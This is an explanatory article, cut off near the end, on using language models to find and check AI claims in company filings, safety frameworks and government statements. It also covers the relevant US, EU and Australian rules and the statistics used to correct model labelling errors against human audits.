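# Using language models to monitor the AI claims of companies and governments

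## What companies and governments claim about AI, and why check it by machine

An AI claim is a public statement by an organisation about artificial intelligence that it uses, builds, invests in, governs or promises to govern. Companies and governments publish more of these statements than people can read, and researchers have begun to use language models to find them, sort them and compare them with evidence. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems trained on text. They can read a passage and answer questions about it.

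Most AI claims come from three groups. Publicly listed companies make theirs in annual reports and in earnings calls, where managers present results to investors. A hypothetical retailer might write that AI now sets the prices in all its stores. AI developers publish model documentation (the cards and technical reports that describe a particular model) and safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. In its framework, Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the company's critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, includes the wording in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), its comparison of twelve frameworks. Government bodies issue strategies, pledges and AI transparency statements, which describe how an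 agency uses and oversees AI. In a statement collected by ANU Cybernetics, at the Australian National University, one Australian department writes that its use of AI is "confined to non-decision making activities".

The best-known complaint about such claims is AI washing, which means exaggerating or falsely claiming the use of AI or investment in it. Simonian (2025), in *AI Washing*, a report for the investment profession's CFA Institute, contrasts two teams of portfolio managers. One has built a model that learns from the firm's data and produces its buy and sell orders. The other picks investments mostly by human judgement, consults language models on some decisions, and advertises an "AI driven" process. Simonian calls the second case "arguably" AI washing. The hedge is fair because the team does use AI, and the dispute is over how much. Simonian also thinks the practice is probably not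 widespread among investment firms and is almost impossible to quantify.

### Four faults of a claim

Claims can have faults other than exaggeration. A checker has to look for a specific fault, because each requires different evidence.

If employees of the invented retailer still set its prices by hand, its claim is false, but only evidence from outside the annual report can show this, such as its spending, patents, job advertisements and staff. Simonian suggests that investors look at the staff first. In Simonian's view, a head of AI who has worked at the firm for a long time but has little training in AI is a good indication that the firm is overstating its use of AI.

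Some claims are too vague to test, meaning that no one could describe an observation that would prove them wrong. A checker can identify these from the text alone. For example, the framework of the developer xAI, as METR quotes it, outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Because of the word "may", nothing xAI does could contradict this statement. But METR also notes that xAI relies on numerical benchmarks more heavily than most developers. One document can therefore contain both testable and untestable claims, so a checker has to assess each sentence separately.

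A promise is neither true nor false when it is published. Magic, a developer of coding models, committed to building detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deploys frontier coding models. To judge whether Magic kept this promise, a checker needs its exact wording and date, evidence that Magic deployed such a model, and evidence about the tests. A lack of published information about the tests is weak evidence of a breach, because a company can run tests without reporting them.

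The last fault is that a statement contradicts another from the same source. Suppose the Australian department quoted above had also published a tender for software that ranks grant applications. The two texts would conflict, but a reader could not tell from them alone which was wrong. The dates also matter, because if the department had changed its practice between the two texts, the later one would be an update rather than a contradiction.

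### What the law requires

AI developers first published safety frameworks voluntarily. METR dates the first to September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework. Three US states have now passed laws that require the largest developers to publish one.

California went first with SB 53, the text of which is archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must also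 publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. The law bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The duty to comply is the most important part for monitoring, because it makes it illegal for a developer to break the promises in its framework.

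New York's RAISE Act repeats most of this almost word for word. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026. One difference affects how vague developers can be. California asks them to describe how they "approach" ten topics, while New York's official text, the State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), calls for a description "in detail" of how they "handle" the same topics. Under the section *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the state will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed a disclosure statement, so outsiders will know which companies to watch.

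Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the annual independent audit as its main step beyond the other two laws. A smaller provision in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to supply their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million in Illinois and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

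The European Union combines a binding law with a voluntary code. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the model's training content (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*). Providers give their technical documentation to the EU's AI Office on request (European Commission, *General FAQ*), so the public does not see it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

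The code of practice offers providers one way to show they comply with the Act. According to the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, its signatories agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

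In Australia the duty falls on government itself and comes from government policy, not statute. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* requires agencies within the policy's scope to publish a transparency statement, review it at least once a year and show when they last updated it. The Digital Transformation Agency says they do not have to list individual uses of AI, so an agency can meet the standard with a statement too general to test.

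| Instrument | Binding? | Status on December 5, 2026 | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | In force since January 1, 2026 | Frameworks, transparency reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Frameworks, transparency reports, list of developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Frameworks, transparency reports, list of developers, redacted audit reports |
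| EU AI Act | Yes | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Summaries of training content |
| EU code of practice | No | Open for signature; published July 10, 2025 | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary |
| Australian policy on government AI | Yes, for agencies in scope | Statements due since February 28, 2025 | Transparency statements |

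None of these instruments requires a listed company to describe its AI in an annual report, although general securities law forbids it to mislead investors if it does. National strategies, summit pledges and the frameworks of smaller developers are also voluntary. The state laws let developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. In California and Illinois, developers send summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models to a state agency, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests.

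### How a language model labels a passage

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in very large amounts of text, and then to follow instructions. To label a passage, usually a sentence and the ones around it, a researcher writes an instruction that contains the passage, a definition of each category and a request for one category name. The model computes probabilities for the words that could come next, and the label it returns is roughly the most likely continuation. Many current models write out some reasoning before giving the label.

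This procedure does not check whether claims are true. For example, a model can correctly label the invented sentence "Our AI platform cut the time to settle a claim by 40 percent" as a claim about present use with a measurable result, even if the platform does not exist. Small changes to the instruction can also change the label. Researchers therefore test the model on a human audit sample, a set of passages that people have labelled. The counts below, also invented, come from 1,000 passages.

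| | People: AI claim | People: not an AI claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category (80 of 120, or 67 percent). Recall is the share of items in the category that the model flags (80 of 100, or 80 percent). Specificity is the share of items outside the category that the model does not flag (860 of 900, or 96 percent).

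When a category is rare, a model with high specificity can still be wrong about most of the passages it flags. If only 10 of the 1,000 passages were AI claims, a model with the same recall and specificity would flag 8 of them along with 44 others, and its precision would drop to 15 percent. Outright falsehoods and broken promises are likely to be rarer than AI claims in general, so a system that looks for them would have even lower precision at the same recall and specificity.

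People also disagree with one another. If a second person replaces the model in the table, the two annotators agree on 940 passages, or 94 percent. Much of that agreement is chance, because one says yes to 10 percent of passages and the other to 12 percent, and they would agree 80.4 percent of the time (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88) even if both answered at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of annotator agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. When two careful people reach only 0.69, some of a model's apparent errors will be passages on which people also disagree.

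### The steps of a monitoring system

Labelling is one step of six.

1. Collect the documents, with their dates, and keep old versions, because organisations edit web pages in place. ANU Cybernetics does this for Australian agencies and displays the changed wording. Even this step can fail: *AI transparency in practice*, a review of those agencies' compliance, found their statements harder to locate than they should be.
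2. Find the passages that concern AI, by keyword search or with a model.
3. Label each passage: whether it describes present use, a plan, a promise or a risk, and how specific it is.
4. Compare the claim with evidence suited to the fault in question, such as spending data for a suspected falsehood or a later report for a promise.
5. Flag the claims that fail, with the passage and the evidence attached.
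6. Have a person review each flag before anyone publishes it or acts on it.

Errors accumulate across the search and labeling steps. If the search finds 80 percent of the relevant passages and the model labels 80 percent of those correctly, the system finds and correctly labels only 64 percent of the relevant passages. The reviewer at the end can throw out false flags but never sees the claims that the system missed. To estimate how many it missed, someone has to read a sample of the original documents.

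### The case for automation, and the first objection

The main reason to use a language model is the volume of text. Suppose 4,000 listed companies each publish 50 passages about AI a year. At one minute per passage, a person would need more than 3,300 hours to label them, close to two working years. A language model can label the same 200,000 passages within days, for cents or less each, and can relabel them whenever the researchers improve a definition. A model also makes it easier to keep up with new statements. Many companies hold earnings calls every quarter, and California developers must publish changes to their frameworks within 30 days.

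The case for using a language model is weaker for small collections. One person can read twelve safety frameworks, and probably should. A model can still help that person notice edits and compare each promise with long model documentation.

The first objection is that text shows what an organisation said, not what it did. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) develops this objection for laws that require developers to disclose their training data. It describes gaps between the laws' purposes and the disclosures they require, between those disclosures and any means of ensuring their accuracy, and between disclosure and any change in what developers do. Outsiders cannot check some disclosures at all. For example, they cannot find out by querying a model whether the people in its training data gave consent, or whether the developer accurately reported its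 data workers' pay. Shen and colleagues suggest that challenges to such disclosures may have to come from consumers, workers or suppliers who know they are wrong.

This objection is strongest against attempts to detect falsehoods and broken promises, because a model cannot establish either from the organisation's own documents alone, however accurate its labels. It is much weaker against attempts to detect vagueness and contradiction, where the documents are the evidence. Outside evidence may also improve, because from 2028 auditors in Illinois will see unredacted material, and their published reports should give a monitoring system better evidence than the developer's own statements. But monitoring could also become harder if organisations publish little, which would leave little to flag, or if laws that punish false statements lead their lawyers to write "may" instead of "will" more often.

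## Finding AI claims in company filings

Comparing a company's AI claims with outside evidence requires finding the claims first. In the United States, public companies must file an annual report called a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. According to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), these reports often approach a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and information about AI is thinly scattered through them.

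### From filing to label

Researchers can download American companies' 10-Ks from EDGAR, the SEC's public database. Every 10-K has the same numbered sections, including a description of the business, a list of risk factors and management's discussion of results. British reports are harder to collect. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, studied 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK listed companies. They first tried converting PDFs from the companies register, but this was slow, expensive and error-prone, so they got most of the text from a commercial provider. The provider covered about 95 percent of companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large companies, but only about 28 percent of companies on AIM, London's market for smaller companies.

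Software then cuts each filing into passages, and researchers must decide how much context to keep. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) keeps one sentence on either side of the sentence that mentions AI, while Jaworski and Sutton keep two paragraphs on either side. A short passage can leave out the sentence explaining that a project is only a trial, but a longer one can contain claims about several organisations, so the model has to identify which claim to label.

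A keyword search then discards nearly all of the text. In Karasan's study, it reduced about 22.9 million sentences to 26,279 passages. A language model reads only the remaining passages and assigns each one a category. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* says its model does not read whole filings because very long inputs may dilute the model's attention and make it more likely to invent things.

### What word lists get wrong

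Finance researchers were counting words in filings long before they took an interest in AI. They often measured a report's tone by the share of its words that appeared on a list of negative words. Harvard researchers had developed one popular list for use in psychology and sociology.

In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) tested that list on 50,115 10-Ks from 1994 to 2008. They found that 73.8 percent of the "negative" word count came from words that are not usually negative in finance. Seven words (tax, costs, loss, capital, cost, expense and expenses) made up more than a quarter of the count, and only "loss" is negative in that context. The list also included "vice", which in a 10-K is usually part of the title "vice-president".

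Some of these errors only add noise. Almost every company writes about tax, so counting the word makes the measure less precise without biasing it toward any one industry. Words like "mine" and "cancer" are a bigger problem because they identify mining and drug companies. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, "mine" alone accounted for more than 25 percent of the negative words. A researcher using the Harvard list could mistake an effect of mining for an effect of pessimism.

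Loughran and McDonald examined every word that appeared in at least 5 percent of the filings and compiled their own list of 2,337 negative words. They then sorted the reports into five groups by their share of negative words. With the Harvard list, stock returns around the filing date showed no pattern across the groups, but with the new list, reports with more negative words had lower returns. The Harvard list did about as well as the new one once they gave less weight to very common words, so part of the problem was how the words were weighted. In *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis* (2015), they examined Diction, another common tool for measuring tone, and judged that it probably misclassified about 83 percent of the optimistic words and 70 percent of the pessimistic words it found in 10-Ks.

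Lists of AI terms have the same weakness. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that compares AI incidents with company disclosures, has to discard passages in which "AI" stands for "accredited investor", is a page label, or is a fragment of a split word or web domain.

### Word embeddings

A list also misses every term its compilers did not think of. Word embeddings help with this problem. An embedding represents a word as a long list of numbers, called a vector, which software learns from the words that appear near it. "Neural network" and "machine learning" both tend to appear near words like "data", "model" and "trained", so their vectors point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

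cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

A value near 1 means that the two terms appear in very similar contexts. A researcher can start with "artificial intelligence", find the closest terms, and add the relevant ones to the keyword list. Embeddings can also show that a list has become outdated. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* used them to track Loughran and McDonald's negative words and found that the words became less negative over time in annual reports.

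But a standard embedding gives each word a single vector that blends all the word's meanings in the training texts. *A Training-Free, Alignment-Free Approach to Corporate Intelligence* (2026) shows how much those meanings differ between companies. In the filings of the drug company Alnylam, the neighbours of "digital" include "taxation", "economy" and "oecd", because Alnylam uses the word almost only when discussing international tax reform. In the filings of Bunge, an agricultural company, "digital" appears close to the names of other companies because of a biographical passage. Both vectors accurately reflect the text, but they would mislead anyone who took "digital" as a sign of what the company does.

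### Reading each hit in context

Language models remove much of this confusion because they interpret words in context. They can tell whether "AI" means "accredited investor" or "artificial intelligence". Users can also ask them whose system a passage describes and whether it is already running, which can't be determined from a word count or a vector.

In *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, Cao, Liu and colleagues combined a keyword list with a language model in two steps. To build the list, they read 350 10-Ks that mention artificial intelligence, 25 for each year from 2010 to 2023, and picked 25 common terms. They then compared the list's results with human reading of another 700 reports, and added three terms at a time until the list reached 99 percent accuracy. The paper defines accuracy as the share of reports picked out by the list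 that human readers also judged to be about AI. This is precision, which does not measure how many relevant reports the list missed.

In the second step, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each keyword with the 400 words on either side of it. The model decided whether the text was really about AI and, if so, assigned it one of five uses: product development, pricing, selling AI products, inventory management or operational efficiency. It also gave a probability and an explanation for each answer, so that the researchers could check its reasoning. They wanted this step because a keyword such as "data mining" can refer to machine learning or to ordinary analysis of customer records.

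Cao and colleagues searched only the business description and management's discussion for uses of AI, which excluded most risk warnings before the model read anything. They found that 83 firms (2.36 percent) disclosed using AI in 2010 and 834 (20.02 percent) did in 2023. Firms with a larger share of AI-skilled employees were more likely to disclose it, which suggests that firms did not mention AI only because it was fashionable.

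A language model does not guarantee high precision, though. Jaworski and Sutton compared labels from their model, Gemini 3 Flash, with human labels on 474 passages. The model found 97 percent of the passages in which a company described its own use of AI, but its precision on that category was only 0.57. It flagged about 250 passages, when only 147 belonged in the category. Jaworski and Sutton accepted any label with a model confidence of at least 0.2, and this low threshold may explain some of the false flags. The 97 percent also covers only passages that passed the keyword search, so it does not count any that the search missed.

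### How much the categories change

*What Corporate AI Text Measures* (2026) compares keyword search with a scheme that sorts documents by whether they contain a substantiated claim by the company itself, a weak one, or no valid one. The study classified 185,551 documents. Of these, 138,606 come from 6,934 US public firms and cover the years from 2015 to 2025 in which each firm was listed.

The study checked the results against a sample labelled by people. When it treated every keyword hit as a substantiated claim, precision was 0.493, meaning about half of the hits were not substantiated claims. With the full category scheme, precision rose to 0.940. Keyword hits also made AI appear more widespread in the economy, as the share of firms with a keyword hit exceeded the share with a substantiated claim by a median of 21.3 percentage points.

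The false hits also changed over time. In the early years, most were unrelated acronyms and other coincidental matches. Later, most came from passages that were about AI but not about the company's own AI. Filtering out unrelated acronyms, the easiest improvement to a keyword search, therefore helps mainly with older filings.

This may explain why keyword searches can look much better in other studies. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) checked 385 random keyword hits from 10-Ks and found that only two were not about AI, a precision of more than 99 percent. But their test was easier, because a sentence only had to be about AI, so one about a competitor's chatbot would pass.

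*What Corporate AI Text Measures* found that weak claims about AI are associated with later substantiated ones, but that 77.0 percent of the firms with a substantiated claim had made no weak claim before it. A monitor that checked only companies that had announced plans would miss most new uses of AI.

The study concludes that company text contains disclosed evidence of AI activity but does not directly measure adoption. How well the text evidence agrees with Census and patent data depends on which benchmark the study uses and how it combines the observations. The precision of 0.940 therefore measures agreement with human readers of the text, not whether the AI systems exist.

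### Four sentences, two methods

Suppose a delivery company's annual report contains the four sentences below. The keywords are "AI", "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot". The last two columns give each sentence's probable label under the three-category scheme and under Jaworski and Sutton's scheme.

| Sentence | Keyword hits | Three-category scheme | Jaworski and Sutton |
|---|---|---|---|
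| "Since March, a machine learning model has planned the routes of all our vans." | 1 | Substantiated claim | Adoption |
| "We intend to introduce AI in our call centres next year." | 1 | Weak claim | General |
| "Our payment processor uses AI and machine learning to screen our transactions for fraud." | 2 | No valid claim by the company | Vendor |
| "Competitors may adopt AI, machine learning and chatbots faster than we do, which could harm our results." | 3 | No valid claim by the company | Risk |

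The keyword count is highest for the risk warning, which contains no information about the company's own use of AI. The working system accounts for only one of the seven hits. Some published analyses use even cruder counts. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* counts a single AI term anywhere in a 10-K as disclosure. By that rule, the number of S&P 500 firms that disclose AI rose from 55 in 2019 to 444 in 2024. The delivery company's risk warning alone would count as disclosure, because it contains "machine learning", which is one of the terms.

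Category schemes also differ from one another because researchers design them to answer different questions. Someone looking for AI washing should not credit the delivery company with its payment processor's system. But Jaworski and Sutton wanted to know where the economy depends on AI, and for that purpose the supplier matters a great deal. They labeled vendors and found that Microsoft was the AI supplier companies named most often in 2025, in 98 reports.

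Plans are harder to classify. Jaworski and Sutton have no category for them, so a dated plan is labelled "general", as vague remarks are. The five uses in the study by Cao and colleagues don't show whether the AI is running, so the call-centre plan and the route planner could both count as operational efficiency. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* scores text from 1, for no mention of current adoption, to 5, for AI at the core of the firm's strategy and financial performance, so a plan would presumably score 1. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence adoption and corporate ESG performance*, separate applied AI from rhetorical mentions in the disclosures of Chinese listed firms. Anyone who wants to revisit a promise a year later needs a separate category for plans, such as the one in Karasan's scheme, which distinguishes operational, planned, pilot, general and uncertain passages.

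### Risk warnings and boilerplate

The fourth sentence in the table is an example of a fast-growing type of text about AI. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies for the reporting years 2020 to 2024. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4 to 43 percent. The share that mentioned it in their business description rose more slowly, from 12 to nearly 25 percent. In 2024, 26 percent of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in their business description.

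Two researchers labelled 444 sentences from 50 companies by hand to see what the warnings contained. Legal and competitive risks were the most common. The large technology companies often attributed societal harm to misuse by third parties and rarely acknowledged their own part in it. The researchers agreed well on legal and societal risks (Cohen's kappas of 0.80 and 0.82) but less well on competitive risks (0.60).

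Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe boilerplate (generic text that could appear in any company's report) as common in all the groups they read, but they did not measure how common. Jaworski and Sutton measured it in British reports. They used their model to rate each risk passage as boilerplate, moderate or substantive, then gave each report its most frequent rating. In 2025, 41.2 percent of reports mentioned AI as a risk. Of those, about 11 percent were rated boilerplate, 78.5 percent moderate and 10.4 percent substantive.

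The 11 percent is less encouraging than it may seem, because many readers would call Jaworski and Sutton's example of a moderate passage, "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations", boilerplate. A substantive passage has to describe how the harm would come about and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Nearly nine in ten of the reports that mention AI risk don't meet that standard. Jaworski and Sutton treat the ratings as approximate because the line between moderate and substantive is subjective. They also point out that companies may have good reasons to be vague, since specific statements can create legal liability.

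### Where the search breaks down

The most serious failure of a keyword search is missing a relevant filing, because nothing in the results shows the omission. A search can miss a company that writes about "intelligent systems" or refers to its software only by a brand name. *Whose Risks Count?* reduces the problem by adding terms like "Autopilot", "Full Self-Driving" and "robotaxis", but someone has to know the brand names in advance. Vocabulary also changes. In the filings that Cao and colleagues studied, "business intelligence" and "data mining" were among the most frequent terms on their list in the early 2010s, while "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" have led since 2018. If a company kept the same software but began describing it with the recent terms, a search for only those terms would make the company look like a new user of AI.

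Estimating how much a search misses takes a lot of reading because AI passages are rare. If Karasan's keyword list had missed as many passages as it found, a person who read 1,000 random sentences from the discarded text would find about one of them on average. Reading whole reports, as Cao and colleagues did, is slower per report but more informative, because one report can contain several missed terms. As models become cheaper, researchers could also drop the keyword search and have a model read every sentence. But even with a specificity of 99.9 percent, a model would wrongly flag about 22,900 of 22.9 million sentences, nearly as many as the passages the keyword search found.

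Repetition, by contrast, inflates the counts. If the delivery company describes its route planner in the business section, under management's discussion, and in next year's report, a count of passages would record three uses of AI. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues had more than 110,000 keyword matches but only 50,700 unique sentences. Whole documents repeat too. The 1,561 British reports for 2025 came from 884 companies, some of which had filed the same report in two formats. Counting companies instead of documents is a simple remedy, though in this case it hardly changed the result (41.6 percent of companies mentioned AI risk, compared with 41.2 percent of reports). *Whose Risks Count?* stores each passage once and links it to every filing that contains it. Neither remedy helps when a company describes one system in different words. A person or a model then has to decide whether two passages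 refer to the same thing.

Finally, companies can leave AI harms out of their filings. Jaworski and Sutton looked for reports of harm that a company's AI had already caused. Their model tagged such passages in seven of the 9,821 reports, and after reading the passages they confirmed real incidents in four. AI probably caused harm at more British companies than that over the six years, but companies have little reason to describe such incidents in an annual report. Lawsuits or incident databases are better places to look.

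Comparisons between groups of companies need the same caution. In 2025, 57.8 percent of reports from companies on London's Main Market mentioned AI risk, against 6.4 percent of those from AIM. AIM companies are generally smaller and may face less risk from AI, but they also follow lighter reporting rules, and the data provider had far fewer of their reports. Jaworski and Sutton could not obtain any machine-readable reports for 107 companies. A monitoring system should therefore record missing documents separately from documents with no AI terms, and should treat neither as evidence that a company does not use AI.

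## How often the model is wrong, and how to correct for it

A language model's labelling errors rarely cancel out. If the model misses more passages than it wrongly flags, a count based on its labels will be too low. Researchers can have people check a sample of passages, then use the results to measure the errors and correct the count. Karasan's study of S&P 500 companies gives enough detail to follow such a correction from start to finish.

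### A small model and a human audit

Karasan asked whether companies report using AI as much as their growing discussion of it suggests. The study covers 33,064 filings from 2017 to 2025: 4,175 annual reports, 12,648 quarterly reports and 16,241 current reports, which announce events such as earnings. A keyword search found 26,279 passages to analyze. Karasan counted a passage as "operational" only if it named the company or one of its units as the user, identified an AI technology and what it was used for, and stated that the technology was already in use.

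The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that Karasan ran locally. It labelled every passage three times, with some randomness so that the runs could differ. A passage received the operational label if at least two runs assigned that label and cited overlapping text as evidence.

A human annotator then labelled 1,000 passages. The first 200 came from a pilot that deliberately over-represented passages the model had flagged or probably missed. Karasan drew the other 800 at random within 150 groups defined by the model's label, the period, the type of filing and the industry. Karasan had decided in advance to use the model's labels without correction only if their precision reached 85 percent, but it was 80.6 percent.

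### From the model's count to a corrected count

The correction starts with the model's count and adjusts it twice:

*p̂* = (1/*N*) × [ Σ<sub>all</sub> *Ŷ* + Σ<sub>first 200</sub> (*Y* − *Ŷ*) + Σ<sub>other 800</sub> (*Y* − *Ŷ*)/*π* ]

Here *p̂* is the estimated share of operational passages and *N* is the total number of passages, 26,279. *Ŷ* is the model's label for a passage (1 for operational, 0 otherwise) and *Y* is the human label, so the first sum is the model's count of operational passages.

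The second sum replaces the model's labels with human ones for the first 200 audited passages. It adds 1 for every operational passage the model missed and subtracts 1 for every passage it wrongly flagged. The third sum does the same for the other 800, but divides each correction by *π*, the probability that the audit would select that passage, because these passages also represent ones that nobody checked. If the audit covered 10 of the 200 passages in a group, *π* would be 0.05, and each error in those 10 would count as 20.

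The model flagged 3,049 passages as operational, or 11.60 percent of all passages. The audit implies that about 590 of these flags were wrong and that the model missed about 1,886 operational passages. The corrected count is 3,049 − 590 + 1,886 = 4,345, or 16.53 percent.

| | Person: operational | Person: not operational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 2,459 | 590 | 3,049 |
| Model does not flag it | 1,886 | 21,344 | 23,230 |
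| Total | 4,345 | 21,934 | 26,279 |

These counts match the error rates that Karasan reports. Precision is 80.6 percent (2,459 / 3,049), recall is 56.6 percent (2,459 / 4,345), and specificity is 97.3 percent (21,344 / 21,934).

The 85 percent condition would have been a poor safeguard because it ignores recall. If the model had reached 85 percent precision with the same recall, it would have flagged about 2,890 passages, and its uncorrected share would have been 11.0 percent. That is even further from the true share, because fewer wrong flags would have offset the passages the model missed. A team that wants to use uncorrected counts should also set a minimum for recall.

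### Much more talk, somewhat more use

Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, AI passages per 100 filings rose 6.3-fold, from 29.31 to 185.38, while the corrected number of operational passages rose 3.3-fold, from 7.55 to 24.94. The operational share of all AI passages therefore fell from 25.76 to 13.45 percent, or by 12.31 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 6.02 to 18.59).

Karasan calls this dilution rather than displacement because reports of operational use became more common, but other talk about AI grew faster. About 89 percent of the increase in AI passages was not about operational use. Most of this was general or uncertain content such as risk warnings and market discussion, and the share of passages about plans hardly changed. The fall in the share about operational use was similar when Karasan held the mix of industries and filing types constant, and it also appeared in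 annual reports alone.

The correction changed the levels more than the trend. On the model's labels alone, the operational share also roughly halved, from 18.41 to 9.33 percent, because the model undercounted by a similar proportion in both periods. Nobody could have known that without the audit. If the model had become better at recognising operational passages over time, for example because companies had started to describe their systems more plainly, its labels could have hidden much of the decline.

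### Weak points in the audit

Karasan measured precision, recall and specificity on the same 1,000 audited passages used to refine the prompt and model settings, so the reported figures are probably too high. The main estimates avoid this problem because Karasan sampled the audited passages within groups that share a model label. The model's count therefore cancels out of the formula, and the overall share depends only on the weighted human labels. The estimates for single years do depend on the model, including the finding that operational passages stayed flat in 2023, when AI passages in general jumped, and rose only in 2024.

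An AI-assisted review changed 126 of the human annotator's values across 68 of the first 200 passages, and the records don't show whether AI also helped to correct the other 800. An AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the model under test, and the audit would then miss them. Using an alternative set of corrected labels for 300 of the passages changes the operational share from 16.53 to 15.73 percent. This small difference is reassuring, but it compares two versions of the labels, not two independent annotators.

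A second annotator would have helped, because people often disagree about rare categories. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared human coders on the tasks of several published studies. In four of them, fewer than 14 percent of the labels were positive. The coders agreed on more than 85 percent of the texts, yet their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does, was below 0.45. Operational passages are almost as rare in Karasan's data. The confidence interval for the overall share, 14.03 to 19.03 percent, accounts for sampling error but not for the annotator's mistakes.

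Finally, the estimate of 1,886 misses depends heavily on a few human labels. Most passages received no operational label in any of the three runs, and the random part of the audit covered 350 of these 22,703 passages, so each audited passage represents about 65 on average. At that weight, 20 to 30 human labels would account for most of the estimated misses, and changing a few labels would noticeably change the total.

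### The methods behind the correction

Karasan's formula is a version of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to combine many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. To estimate a share, they average the model's labels over the large collection that has no human labels, then subtract the model's average error in the human-labelled sample, which they call the rectifier. For averages, this is the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used.

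The method does not require the model to be accurate. A poor model only makes the result less precise, as the 95 percent interval shows:

estimate ± 1.96 × √( *σ*²<sub>error</sub>/*n* + *σ*²<sub>model</sub>/*N* )

Here *n* is the number of human-labelled passages, *N* is now the number of unlabelled ones, *σ*²<sub>error</sub> is the variance of the model's errors and *σ*²<sub>model</sub> is the variance of its labels. Since *N* is usually huge, the first term dominates. With human labels alone, the width of the interval would depend on the variance of the true labels, so using the model narrows the interval whenever its errors vary less than the true labels do.

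At Karasan's error rates, a simple random audit of 1,000 passages would give a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points from the human labels alone. Adding the model's labels would reduce it to about 1.9, as much as roughly 440 more human labels would. The study's own margin is wider, at 2.5 points. Its audit concentrated on passages that the model had flagged or nearly flagged, which measures precision well but leaves fewer labels for the large group where the misses are.

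A later refinement multiplies the model's contribution by an adjustable weight. A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased, and that a well-chosen weight guarantees an estimate at least as precise as one from human labels alone.

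Researchers often want to explain labels as well as count them, for example by testing whether banks report less AI use than software companies. Suppose 20 percent of the AI passages in both industries are operational, but the model finds 70 percent of them in software filings and only 40 percent in bank filings, which are worded more cautiously. If there are no false flags, the measured shares would be 14 percent for software and 8 percent for banks, even though the true shares are equal. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) simulated a problem of this kind. With labels that were 90 percent accurate, a nominal 95 percent confidence interval contained the true value only 40 percent of the time.

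Their solution, design-based supervised learning, gives every document a corrected value to use in the later analysis:

corrected value = *ĝ* + (*R*/*π*) × (*Y* − *ĝ*)

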